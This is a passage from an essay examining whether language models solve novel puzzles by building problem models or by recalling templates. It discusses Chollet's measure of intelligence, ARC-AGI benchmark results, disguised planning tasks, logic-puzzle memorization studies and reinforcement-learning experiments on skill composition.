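In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argued that skill at a known task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill by building in knowledge of the task, which he calls priors, or by giving the system a huge amount of practice, which he calls experience. A program that looks up the best move for every position in noughts and crosses plays perfectly but is useless at any other game. Crooks and McNeil's most heavily practised students were a milder case, because they were fast but inflexible.

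Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into new skill. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages this ratio over many tasks:

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

Generalization difficulty is roughly the part of the solution that earlier practice did not supply. All three quantities are amounts of information. If two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same score, one after three examples and the other after three million, the formula ranks the first system far higher.

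Nobody can calculate this ratio for a language model. That would require a full account of what the model had already learned. The ratio also depends on a measure of information, the length of the shortest program that produces something, which is impossible to compute in general. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a practical substitute. Its puzzles assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, concepts that small children seem to grasp, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples of it.

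### One puzzle and two rules

This made-up puzzle is much smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 is the black background.

| Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 4 4 4 | 0 0 0 | 6 0 0 |
| 5 5 5 | 5 5 5 | 7 0 0 | 7 0 0 | 8 8 0 |
| 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 | 9 9 9 |

In both examples, only the middle bar survives. Example 1 would also fit a rule of keeping the longest bar, but in example 2 the shortest bar survives. Keeping only the middle bar in the test input leaves the two 8s and turns everything else to 0.

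A person sees coloured bars, but language models usually get the grid as text. Digits have an order that colours lack. The surviving bar has the highest digit in both examples, so "keep the bar with the highest digit" fits them too. On the test input, that rule keeps the 9s and gives the wrong answer. If the 9s had been in the middle, both rules would have given the same grid, and a correct answer would not show which rule the solver had used.

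Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, looked for rules of this sort. Melanie Mitchell, who raised the warning about Clever Hans, is a co-author. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple puzzles about concepts such as inside and outside, and asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the output grid and the rule in words. They sorted the rules by hand into three groups, depending on whether a rule matched the puzzle's intended idea, fitted the examples in some other way, or was wrong.

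In one puzzle, a row of coloured cells becomes a single cell with the colour from the middle of the row. Claude's rule was to find the values that appear least often, sort them and return the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In another, the intended rule removes the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, broke ties by colour number and removed the first two, which fitted the examples but failed on the test.

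With text grids and medium reasoning effort, o3 got 77.1% of the answers right, Gemini 66.0% and Claude 60.2%. People, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73.0%. Although o3 was slightly more accurate than people, the rules the models stated captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's rules did. A model may not have used the rule it stated, though the output grid followed the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked.

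Using an unintended rule is different from recalling a template. Claude is unlikely to have read anywhere that the answer is the second smallest of the least frequent values, so it presumably worked this out from the examples. That is a kind of model building, but it relies on features that people would ignore and that will mislead the solver once someone recolours the grid.

Testing a rule on more grids can reveal that it works only by luck. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model they tested, got 63.5% of the grids right. Even the best model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of puzzles. At Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy, that figure would be about 1% if successes fell at random (0.635 to the tenth power), and about 63% if the model either found the rule and applied it perfectly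 or missed it completely. The models therefore often found a rule that worked on only some grids, or found the right rule but made mistakes writing out the grid.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and take people about 30 seconds each. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best contest entry reached 53.5% through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights using each puzzle's examples before the model answers. A preview of o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort. The high-effort run was estimated to cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier set.

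ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complicated. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out what a symbol means within that puzzle. People need about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's contest scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Larger systems scored higher but cost more. ARC Prize's results post from December 2025, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6% for $2.20 per task and a system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro at 54% for $30 per task.

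ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules, the controls or even the goal. The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a strong human player finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)².

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count more, so finishing only the first of five levels, in as many actions as the person, earns 1/15 of a game's points.

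At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4% and GPT-5.4 0.2%. The models failed almost completely, but the scoring is also strict. A model would get 0.5% by finishing only the first level of one game out of 13, as efficiently as a good human player. The human score of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, so many people may have got stuck.

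By November 2026, the leading models scored close to the maximum on all three scales. The table combines the scores on ARC Prize's *Results* page with those that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives for the same models under ARC Prize's standard test conditions.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3, listed score (%) | ARC-AGI-3, standard conditions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 70.3 |
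| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.1 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.5 | 49.8 |

The last two columns differ because of the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Under the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes it when it gets too long.

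This made an even bigger difference to earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026 with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 38.3% once OpenAI turned on two settings to retain and summarize that reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six with the new settings. Much of the original failure was therefore forgetting, so a language model that scores poorly when its reasoning is discarded every turn may still be able to build a model of the game.

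### What the games reveal about model building

A player can finish many levels without understanding them. In *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) present a program that keeps a map of the screens it has seen and the actions it has tried. It learns nothing, yet it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels in an early version of ARC-AGI-3, far more than the language models of the time solved.

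Counting actions helps to rule out that kind of success, because a blind search would need far more actions than GPT-6 Astra used. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares this model, an earlier version of the one in the table, with about 500 members of the public. With the provider adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and about half as many on average.

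The model's notes are also good evidence. Astra invented a compact notation for each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One note read "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". In a separate setup that let it run code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for combat and moving guards, and a script to compare its predictions with what happened. This is almost a textbook example of a problem model, built from observation because the game came with no problem statement. Astra also did plenty of recombining, since parts of the model, such as the maze search, are standard methods.

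Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. By comparison, ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Cheaper systems score nearly as well. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that run offline on a single graphics card and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses about each game. They scored 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard without training on the test games.

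### How a puzzle type stops being new

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing old answers does not help with a new one. But a laboratory can still train a model on this type of puzzle, which is a case of task-type exposure. The model writes and attempts thousands of similar puzzles, and the laboratory checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, few of the rules in a private test set will be far from one the model has practised.

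The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this has happened to the first two versions of ARC, whether or not anyone intended it. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given grids of bare numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or any colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC material. It is weaker evidence that the model was deliberately trained on the puzzles, because people have discussed them and posted solutions online since 2019.

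The same report's account of how laboratories could train for ARC-AGI-1 is hard to reconcile with its claim that no previously learned heuristics help with the test, and the account of training seems closer to the truth. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. The winner of the previous year's contest had scored 24% on the private puzzles. A model that small can have hardly any general knowledge, so its skill presumably came from practice on similar puzzles, which is consistent with Chollet's argument.

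Claude Opus 5's results started an argument about whether the same thing was happening to the games. In July 2026 it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from the previous official record of 7.8%, but it was among the first models whose developers could have seen the format in advance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning then tested it on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games, where it improved on its predecessor by much less. It wrote out the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than its predecessor in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

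Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single bad game could be a one-off, and that the older model had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Kamradt is right that one game proves little. The gap between the two overall improvements is more interesting, though different scoring could explain some of it.

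ARC-AGI-3's designers had expected this, so they published only 25 easy games and kept private 110 harder ones with mostly different mechanics. They also treated two games as near-duplicates if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than the two separate solutions combined. These measures make it harder to train for particular private games. They do much less to stop a laboratory from training on a wide variety of games with hidden rules, which might also be a good way to teach a model to explore.

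### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), Apple researchers instead made four classic puzzles gradually larger, which lengthened the solutions without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 disks, 1,023 for 10 and 32,767 for 15.

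The experimenters compared reasoning models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with ordinary versions of similar models. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote much less. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds of model solved none. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less working, even though they had room for more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

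Accuracy can collapse this way without a breakdown in reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete 7 disks about 88% of the time, 10 disks about 36% of the time, and 15 disks almost never. Most people working without paper would also make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves.

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, with an AI model as co-author. It made three objections. First, listing every move for the largest towers would exceed the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were stopping for that reason. Second, another puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river under certain restrictions, has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, yet models lost points for not solving it. Third, several models easily wrote a program that prints the moves for 15 disks when Lawsen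 asked for one.

Lawsen later described the reply as a joke, and some of its arithmetic was wrong, but its objection about the river puzzle is correct. Its objection about output limits explains only some of the failures. At ten tokens per move, 15 disks would need over 300,000 tokens, which was too many for these models. But the models were already failing at 10 disks, which would need only about 10,000 tokens, well within their limits. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated two of the experiments. They had models solve the tower a few moves at a time, so that length was less of a problem, and the models still began to fail at around 8 disks. On river puzzles that had solutions, however, models managed more than 100 pairs.

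Both sides' Tower of Hanoi results do little to separate recall from model building, because they are about executing a known method. The short recursive program that solves the puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model that writes it may be recalling a template. A model that knows the method but loses its place on move 600 has failed to carry out a template.

In the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could nearly always solve a 5-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed a three-pair river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11, usually going wrong after about four moves. The experimenters suggested that the model had seen few larger river puzzles because they are rare online. That is plausible, but each move in the river puzzle is also harder to find. A simple rule gives every move in the tower, whereas the river puzzle requires looking ahead and sometimes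 bringing people back.

### Blocks with other names

Blocksworld is an old planning problem in which a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. It has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block and unstack it. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a disguised version, Mystery Blocksworld, which renames these actions "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast". It also renames the facts, so a block on the table is a "planet", a clear block is a "province", and an empty hand is "harmony".

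The prompt states all the rules. For example, a solver may "attack" an object only if it is a "planet" and a "province" and there is "harmony". Attacking replaces harmony with "pain", which allows the solver to "overcome" that object from another one, so that the first "craves" the second. If the goal is for *a* to crave *b*, the plan is to attack *a* and then overcome it from *b*. In ordinary words, the arm picks up block *a* and stacks it on block *b*.

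This disguise changes only the names, whereas a counterfactual variant changes one of the rules. Every plan for an ordinary problem therefore has an exact equivalent in the disguised version, and a conventional planning program does equally well on both. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the ordinary problems and 4.3% of the disguised ones. The steps were identical, so GPT-4 must have been relying heavily on what it had read about blocks.

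In September 2024, the same group tested o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. No earlier language model had reached 5% on the disguised problems. In a third version, which replaced the words with random strings of letters, o1-preview solved 37.3%. This score may be lower because random strings are harder to keep track of, or because the version with real words had been public for about two years. Otherwise, if misleading meanings were the main obstacle, the random strings should have been easier, since they have no irrelevant meaning to mislead the model as a word like "attack" does.

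Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp found in 2025 that GPT-5 solved about as many ordinary planning tasks as LAMA, a strong conventional planner. Disguised names still lowered its score, but by much less than in earlier models, so the 2023 result was specific to the models of that time. It is less clear how newer models solve the disguised tasks. A model might work directly from the stated rules, or it might notice that "attack" behaves like picking up a block and translate the problem back into one it knows. The second strategy uses a template, but the model must understand how the rules fit together to find the right one.

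### When the solver cannot see the puzzle

A model can also fail an unfamiliar test because it misreads the input. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) presents ActiveVision, a test with 17 kinds of visual task in realistic images, such as counting tangled loops of rope, following a chain of arrows and finding the route through a hedge maze. The three people who took the test averaged 96.1%, at about half a minute per item. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested without tools, got 10.6% (9 of 85 items), and Claude Fable 5 got 3.5%.

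Those are among the largest gaps between people and models on any recent test. The tasks need almost no discovery of rules, since each question specifies exactly what to count or follow, so the gaps don't necessarily show a failure to handle something new. More reasoning made little difference. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its highest setting lifted its score from 2.4% to 10.6%, at nearly a hundred times the cost per item. When the models had to trace a path, most went wrong within the first step or two.

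Letting models write image-processing programs raised the best score to 50.6%, but errors remained. In one maze, Claude wrote a program with a sound method, which was to separate hedges from paths and then fill in the connected path. The program mistook a shadowed hedge for an opening, so the route went straight through the hedge, and Claude accepted the result.

ActiveVision has no text version to compare with, because its designers chose images for being hard to describe in words. In the ConceptARC study, Beger and colleagues gave o3 the same puzzles as numbers and as pictures, and its accuracy fell from 77.1% with numbers to 5.6% with pictures. Yet a substantial share of the rules that models stated for the pictures captured the intended idea. Models often stated such a rule but could not produce the correct grid, sometimes because they got its size wrong. Scoring only the grids would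 have made them look incapable of finding the rule.

### Distance from data that nobody can see

Each of these tests is meant to be unlike the training data, but in a different way. Disguised Blocksworld has strange wording but an ordinary method. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi has a famous method but an unusually long solution. A private ARC-AGI-3 game now has a familiar format, and its mechanics may or may not resemble practice material that a laboratory generated. A problem can be out-of-distribution in one of these respects and routine in the others, so calling a puzzle "novel" means little without specifying what is new about it.

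The method needed to solve a puzzle matters most in judging whether a model could use a template. The ARC designers' check for similar games suggests a way to measure how close a new problem's method is to those already practised. If the solutions to practised problems make the solution to a new one much shorter to write down, the new problem is close to them, however different it looks. This is essentially the generalization difficulty in Chollet's formula. Applying it to a language model would require the model's training data, including any unpublished synthetic puzzles that its developer generated.

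People outside a laboratory have only indirect evidence of what its model practised on. They can confirm that a puzzle is newer than the model, keep it private and check that it does not resemble anything public, but these steps do not rule out internal practice on similar puzzles. They can also check whether a large gain on a famous benchmark carries over to an obscure one, as Ning did with Witness. A gain on the famous benchmark alone suggests targeted practice, while a gain on both could come from better reasoning or just broader practice.

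Laboratories could settle part of this without releasing any data by reporting whether they trained on ARC-like puzzles or games with hidden rules, roughly how many, and how a model trained without them would have scored. Until they do, researchers who want to know exactly how far a test is from the training data have to choose that data themselves, which usually means working with much smaller models.

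## Training models on controlled data to see what they can go beyond

Researchers can most easily control part of a model's training data by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples. The model's earlier training data is still unknown, so some groups instead train a network from scratch on program-generated text. These groups know exactly which test problems are new to the network and in what way, but the problems are artificial.

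### Knights and knaves

In a classic type of logic puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Ann says that Bob is a knave, and Bob says that they are both knights. Bob's statement can't be true, because Ann would then be a knight who had just said something false. So Bob is a knave, which makes Ann's statement true and Ann a knight. If Bob instead says that at least one of them is a knave, he must be a knight, because a knave who said this would be telling the truth. Ann is then the knave, so a solver that repeats the first answer will be wrong about both people.

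Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, wrote a program that generates such puzzles for two to eight people and makes small changes that alter the answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, then calculated a memorization score:

score = accuracy × (1 − share of solved puzzles still solved after a small change).

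Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 36 of those 90 after the change. The share is 36/90, or 0.4, so the score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A score near zero is ambiguous because a model gets one if it reliably solves nearly all the puzzles or if it solves almost none.

Unreliability also raises the score. A model that has memorized nothing, but solves any puzzle of this kind with probability 0.7, will score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Whatever that probability is, the score can't exceed 0.25 if the altered puzzles are equally hard. On the eight-person training puzzles, scores reached about 0.5, so the models had almost certainly memorized many of the answers.

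The models also got better at puzzles they had not seen, even as they memorized more, and practice with one number of people generally helped with other numbers. This happened even when the training examples gave only the answers, with no working. As Llama's training went on, its memorization score rose, but it failed a smaller share of its solved puzzles after they were changed. Made-up numbers show how both can happen. Suppose a model at first solves 40 of 100 puzzles and still solves 12 of those after the change, then later solves 95 and still solves 50. Its score rises from 0.28 to 0.45, while the share it fails drops from 70% to 47%. Memorizing some answers evidently did not stop the models from learning something more general.

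What the models learned may still have been a template. Changing one statement is only a simple perturbation, so the score cannot show whether a model is using a learned procedure. Another experiment, closer to a counterfactual variant, redefined knights as liars and knaves as truth-tellers, which reverses every answer. The fine-tuned models got almost none of these puzzles right, far fewer than they would have by guessing, which suggests that they kept using the ordinary meanings.

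Knights and Knaves puzzles have been in print since at least 1978, so both models had probably been trained on many of them before the experiment began. Fine-tuning may have strengthened a procedure they already had. To rule that out, researchers have to control the pretraining too.

### School problems from a generator

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a network of about 100 million weights, similar to OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2, only on generated school math problems. A simplified example might state that each music room has 9 desks, each art room has 4 more desks than each music room, and each gym has twice as many mats as each art room has desks, then ask how many desks each art room has. The shortest solution is 9 + 4 = 13, which leaves out the gym. The real problems have many more quantities, in shuffled order. To keep the numbers small, their arithmetic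 wraps around to 0 at 23, so 17 + 13 is 7.

The experimenters defined a "template" as a complete worked solution with its names and numbers removed. Their harder problems, with 21 operations each, have at least 90 trillion possible templates, far more than the network could store. They also divided the templates so that none appeared in both training and testing.

The network solved 99% of new problems of the lengths it was trained on. After training on problems with up to 21 operations, it also solved most problems with 28 to 32, though accuracy fell to around 80% on the hardest. It almost never calculated a quantity it did not need, so it was not just working out everything it could until it reached the answer. GPT-4 is far larger than this tiny network but did not have the same training. Given a few worked examples in its prompt, it could not reliably solve even the medium-difficulty set.

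Ye and colleagues conclude that the network learned a reasoning skill instead of memorizing templates, which is correct under their narrow definition of "template". But the network did learn one general procedure, which is to find the quantities that the question depends on and calculate them in a workable order. To follow it, the network has to represent how the quantities in each problem depend on each other, and this representation is a model of the problem. The experiment shows that a learned procedure can include building a model of each new problem, so evidence of a familiar procedure is not necessarily evidence against model building.

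The new problems were still very regular because they all came from the same generator, with the same kinds of sentences and relations between quantities. Training did not require the network to handle problems that needed a different kind of solution.

### Harder problems, combined methods and new methods

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested three ways a problem can go beyond the training problems, which they adapted from Margaret Boden's classification of creativity. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 mathematics problems at a time using GRPO, the reinforcement learning method from the coin-toss experiments. The problems came from generators, which reduces the concern that this model family had already seen them in earlier training.

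*Exploratory* generalization means using a known method on a harder instance. For example, a model might be trained to count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of an octagon, then be tested on a 12-sided figure. Reinforcement learning often helped. On one type of logic puzzle, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels used in training and 53 points at harder ones. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. But training on all four easier levels of problems about greatest common factors left accuracy on the hardest level at 3%.

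*Compositional* generalization means recombining methods that the model practised separately. In one example, the model practises finding the greatest common factor of two whole numbers and, separately, finding the roots of a polynomial. The test problem is to find the greatest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. These factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. Training improved the separate skills, often by a lot, but brought no improvement on this combination and only a few points on most others. The two largest gains, 7.5 and 15 points, came from pairs of closely related skills.

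*Transformative* generalization means switching to a different method because the practised one has become impractical. In one practice problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's by considering each possible number of c's in turn. In the test problem, it must count the words of length n it can make from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going through the cases is now very laborious. It is easier to take the 3ⁿ words that unlimited letters would allow and subtract the three that need n copies of one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

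On most problems of this kind, accuracy stayed near zero after training. The one notable gain was 10 points, and the model's working showed that it was still using the old method on versions easy enough to allow it. On matrix rank problems, training on the ordinary versions raised accuracy on those by 56 points but lowered accuracy on the versions that needed a different approach by 30 points, from 70%. Luchins's students lost flexibility in much the same way, but the model did so in only one of the seven transformative settings.

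These methods were new only relative to the practice problems. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique that must have appeared many times in Qwen2.5's earlier training data. Qwen2.5 therefore failed to switch to a method it had probably already encountered, an easier task than inventing one.

### What repeated attempts reveal

When a model does improve after reinforcement learning, it may have gained a method or just become more likely to use one that it already had. To investigate, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, and give both many attempts at each problem. Their usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c of them are correct,

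pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are wrong. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@1 is 1 − 8/10, or 20%, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A benchmark score is the average over all its problems.

The ranking of two models by pass@k can depend on k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts, while the trained version always solves one and never solves the other. The trained model's pass@1 is 50%, compared with 5% for the base model. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will still solve only one.

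In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Reinforcement learning | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
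| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's score on a single attempt, but after 450 training steps the model solved about 43 fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made models better at finding solutions already within the base model's range, and often narrowed that range. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning raised its scores however many attempts it was given.

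One weakness is that a model may reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working on the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for five of the six AIME problems they could judge. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

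Some of the comparisons left little room for improvement. On MATH-500, much of which Qwen2.5 had probably memorized, the base model's pass@256 was already 96.2%. It is also debatable whether a model has a method if it produces it only once in 256 attempts. Even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so the answer depends on how many attempts count as reasonable. And the base model might build a problem model during a correct attempt, so knowing where a method came from does not settle whether the model is recalling a template.

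### Teaching f and g, then testing f(g(x))

The training may have been too short to justify this pessimism. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites *ProRL* (2025) as reporting that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model misses even with extensive sampling. In the experiment in the table, however, pass@256 kept falling as training continued, so longer training is not enough by itself. The choice of training problems probably matters too.

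Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using 25 functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters. For example, func_16 deletes adjacent duplicates, so aab becomes ab, and func_15 puts brackets around each letter. Applying func_16 and then func_15 to aab gives «a»«b», while the opposite order gives «a»«a»«b».

Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function does. From then on, the prompts gave only the functions' names, so the model had to remember their effects. The experimenters trained the model on one group of functions with reinforcement learning and tested it on combinations of the others.

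Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy on nested pairs stayed below 25%. A model that could apply one function after another with that 90% reliability would get about 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, of the pairs right. Reinforcement learning on pairs had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on three nested functions from 5% to about 30% and on four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never practised either. Training on the same pairs with rejection fine-tuning, in which a model imitates its own successful attempts, brought almost no such improvement.

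This may explain OMEGA's negative result, since the model there only practised skills separately. The ability to combine functions also carried over to Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target. After training on the string functions, a model that had learned Countdown's basic steps but never practised combining them solved 35% of the three-step problems.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier comparisons found no new skills partly because the base models could already solve most of the problems. In their own tests, reinforcement learning clearly raised pass@k on problems where the base model's score was near zero. But Llama's training data presumably included a lot of code in which one function is nested inside another. Abdulsalam and colleagues object that reinforcement learning may therefore have strengthened a general tendency to combine functions rather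 than created one.

### A shortcut forms during training

Abdulsalam and colleagues removed that uncertainty by training a small network from scratch on a made-up system of rewriting rules. One rule might replace *ae* with *c*, and another might replace *bc* with *a*. Together, they reduce *bae* to *bc* and then to *a*. Pretraining included only single steps of this kind, in random sequences. In reinforcement learning, the network had to reduce a long string to one letter and received a reward only if the final letter was right.

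The experimenters made some strings too long to reduce one step at a time within the 256 tokens allowed, so the network had to find shortcuts, such as going directly from *bae* to *a*. The pretrained network solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each problem. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. Its records show that it first became better at the single steps, then began merging them, and later reused the merged steps on other problems.

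Rejection fine-tuning again did worse. It also produced many shortcuts, but most were invalid. The reward depended only on the last letter, so a successful attempt could contain a bad step, and rejection fine-tuning trained the model to copy the whole attempt. GRPO also used failed attempts, so when a bad step appeared more often in them than in successful ones, training made that step less likely.

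The shortcuts still depended on suitable pretraining, and mostly failed to appear when the pretraining data contained the same number of reductions but fewer in a row. So reinforcement learning built shortcuts that the network did not have in usable form, using pieces it had already learned.

Qwen3-4B, a larger model with ordinary pretraining, gave similar results on simplifying logic circuits. After learning to remove one component at a time, it rarely solved problems too long for this method, even in 1,024 attempts. With GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at four increasing levels of difficulty, in at most 16 attempts each. It also learned to replace "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, since "Y exclusive-or Y" is always false. Training had never required this shortcut, but the model applied it correctly on seven of the nine test circuits that needed it.

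A merged step that works for any X and Y is a solution template, so these experiments show how a template can form. The model first had to work out the shortcut from smaller steps, and after enough practice it could apply the shortcut directly. This makes it harder to treat recalling and working out as rival abilities.

### When practice at combining helps

Other recent work mostly supports the view that models need practice at combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems, joined so that the answer to one became part of the next, then tested them on chains of three. The comparison models had reinforcement learning on the original, separate problems.

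| Model size (weights) | Trained on separate problems (%) | Trained on pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27 | 69.39 |
| 8 billion | 46.42 | 73.73 |
| 14 billion | 70.09 | 80.35 |
| 30 billion | 58.49 | 78.38 |

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) adds that training on tasks that combine skills also improves the individual skills, but training on the individual skills may not be enough for a model to do the combined tasks.

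In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five algebra problems did not help a model that could solve each part separately unless its earlier fine-tuning had included some chains of two. This seems to conflict with the string-function experiments, but what the models could do before reinforcement learning may explain the difference. If a model solves a chain once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts at a time, all 16 will fail 98% of the time, so GRPO will usually have no successes to compare with the failures. Yuan and colleagues' model practised only pairs and could already solve a few problems with three functions, so it probably had more successes to learn from.

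Even successful training can leave specific gaps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of models' Countdown solutions. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and find solutions with structures they had not seen. But they remained weak at expressions nested on the right, such as 9 − (8 − (7 − 2)). A model writes from left to right, so it may have to commit to the 9 before it has worked out the rest. A general ability to combine steps should not depend so much on where the brackets are.

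### Repeated and fresh solutions

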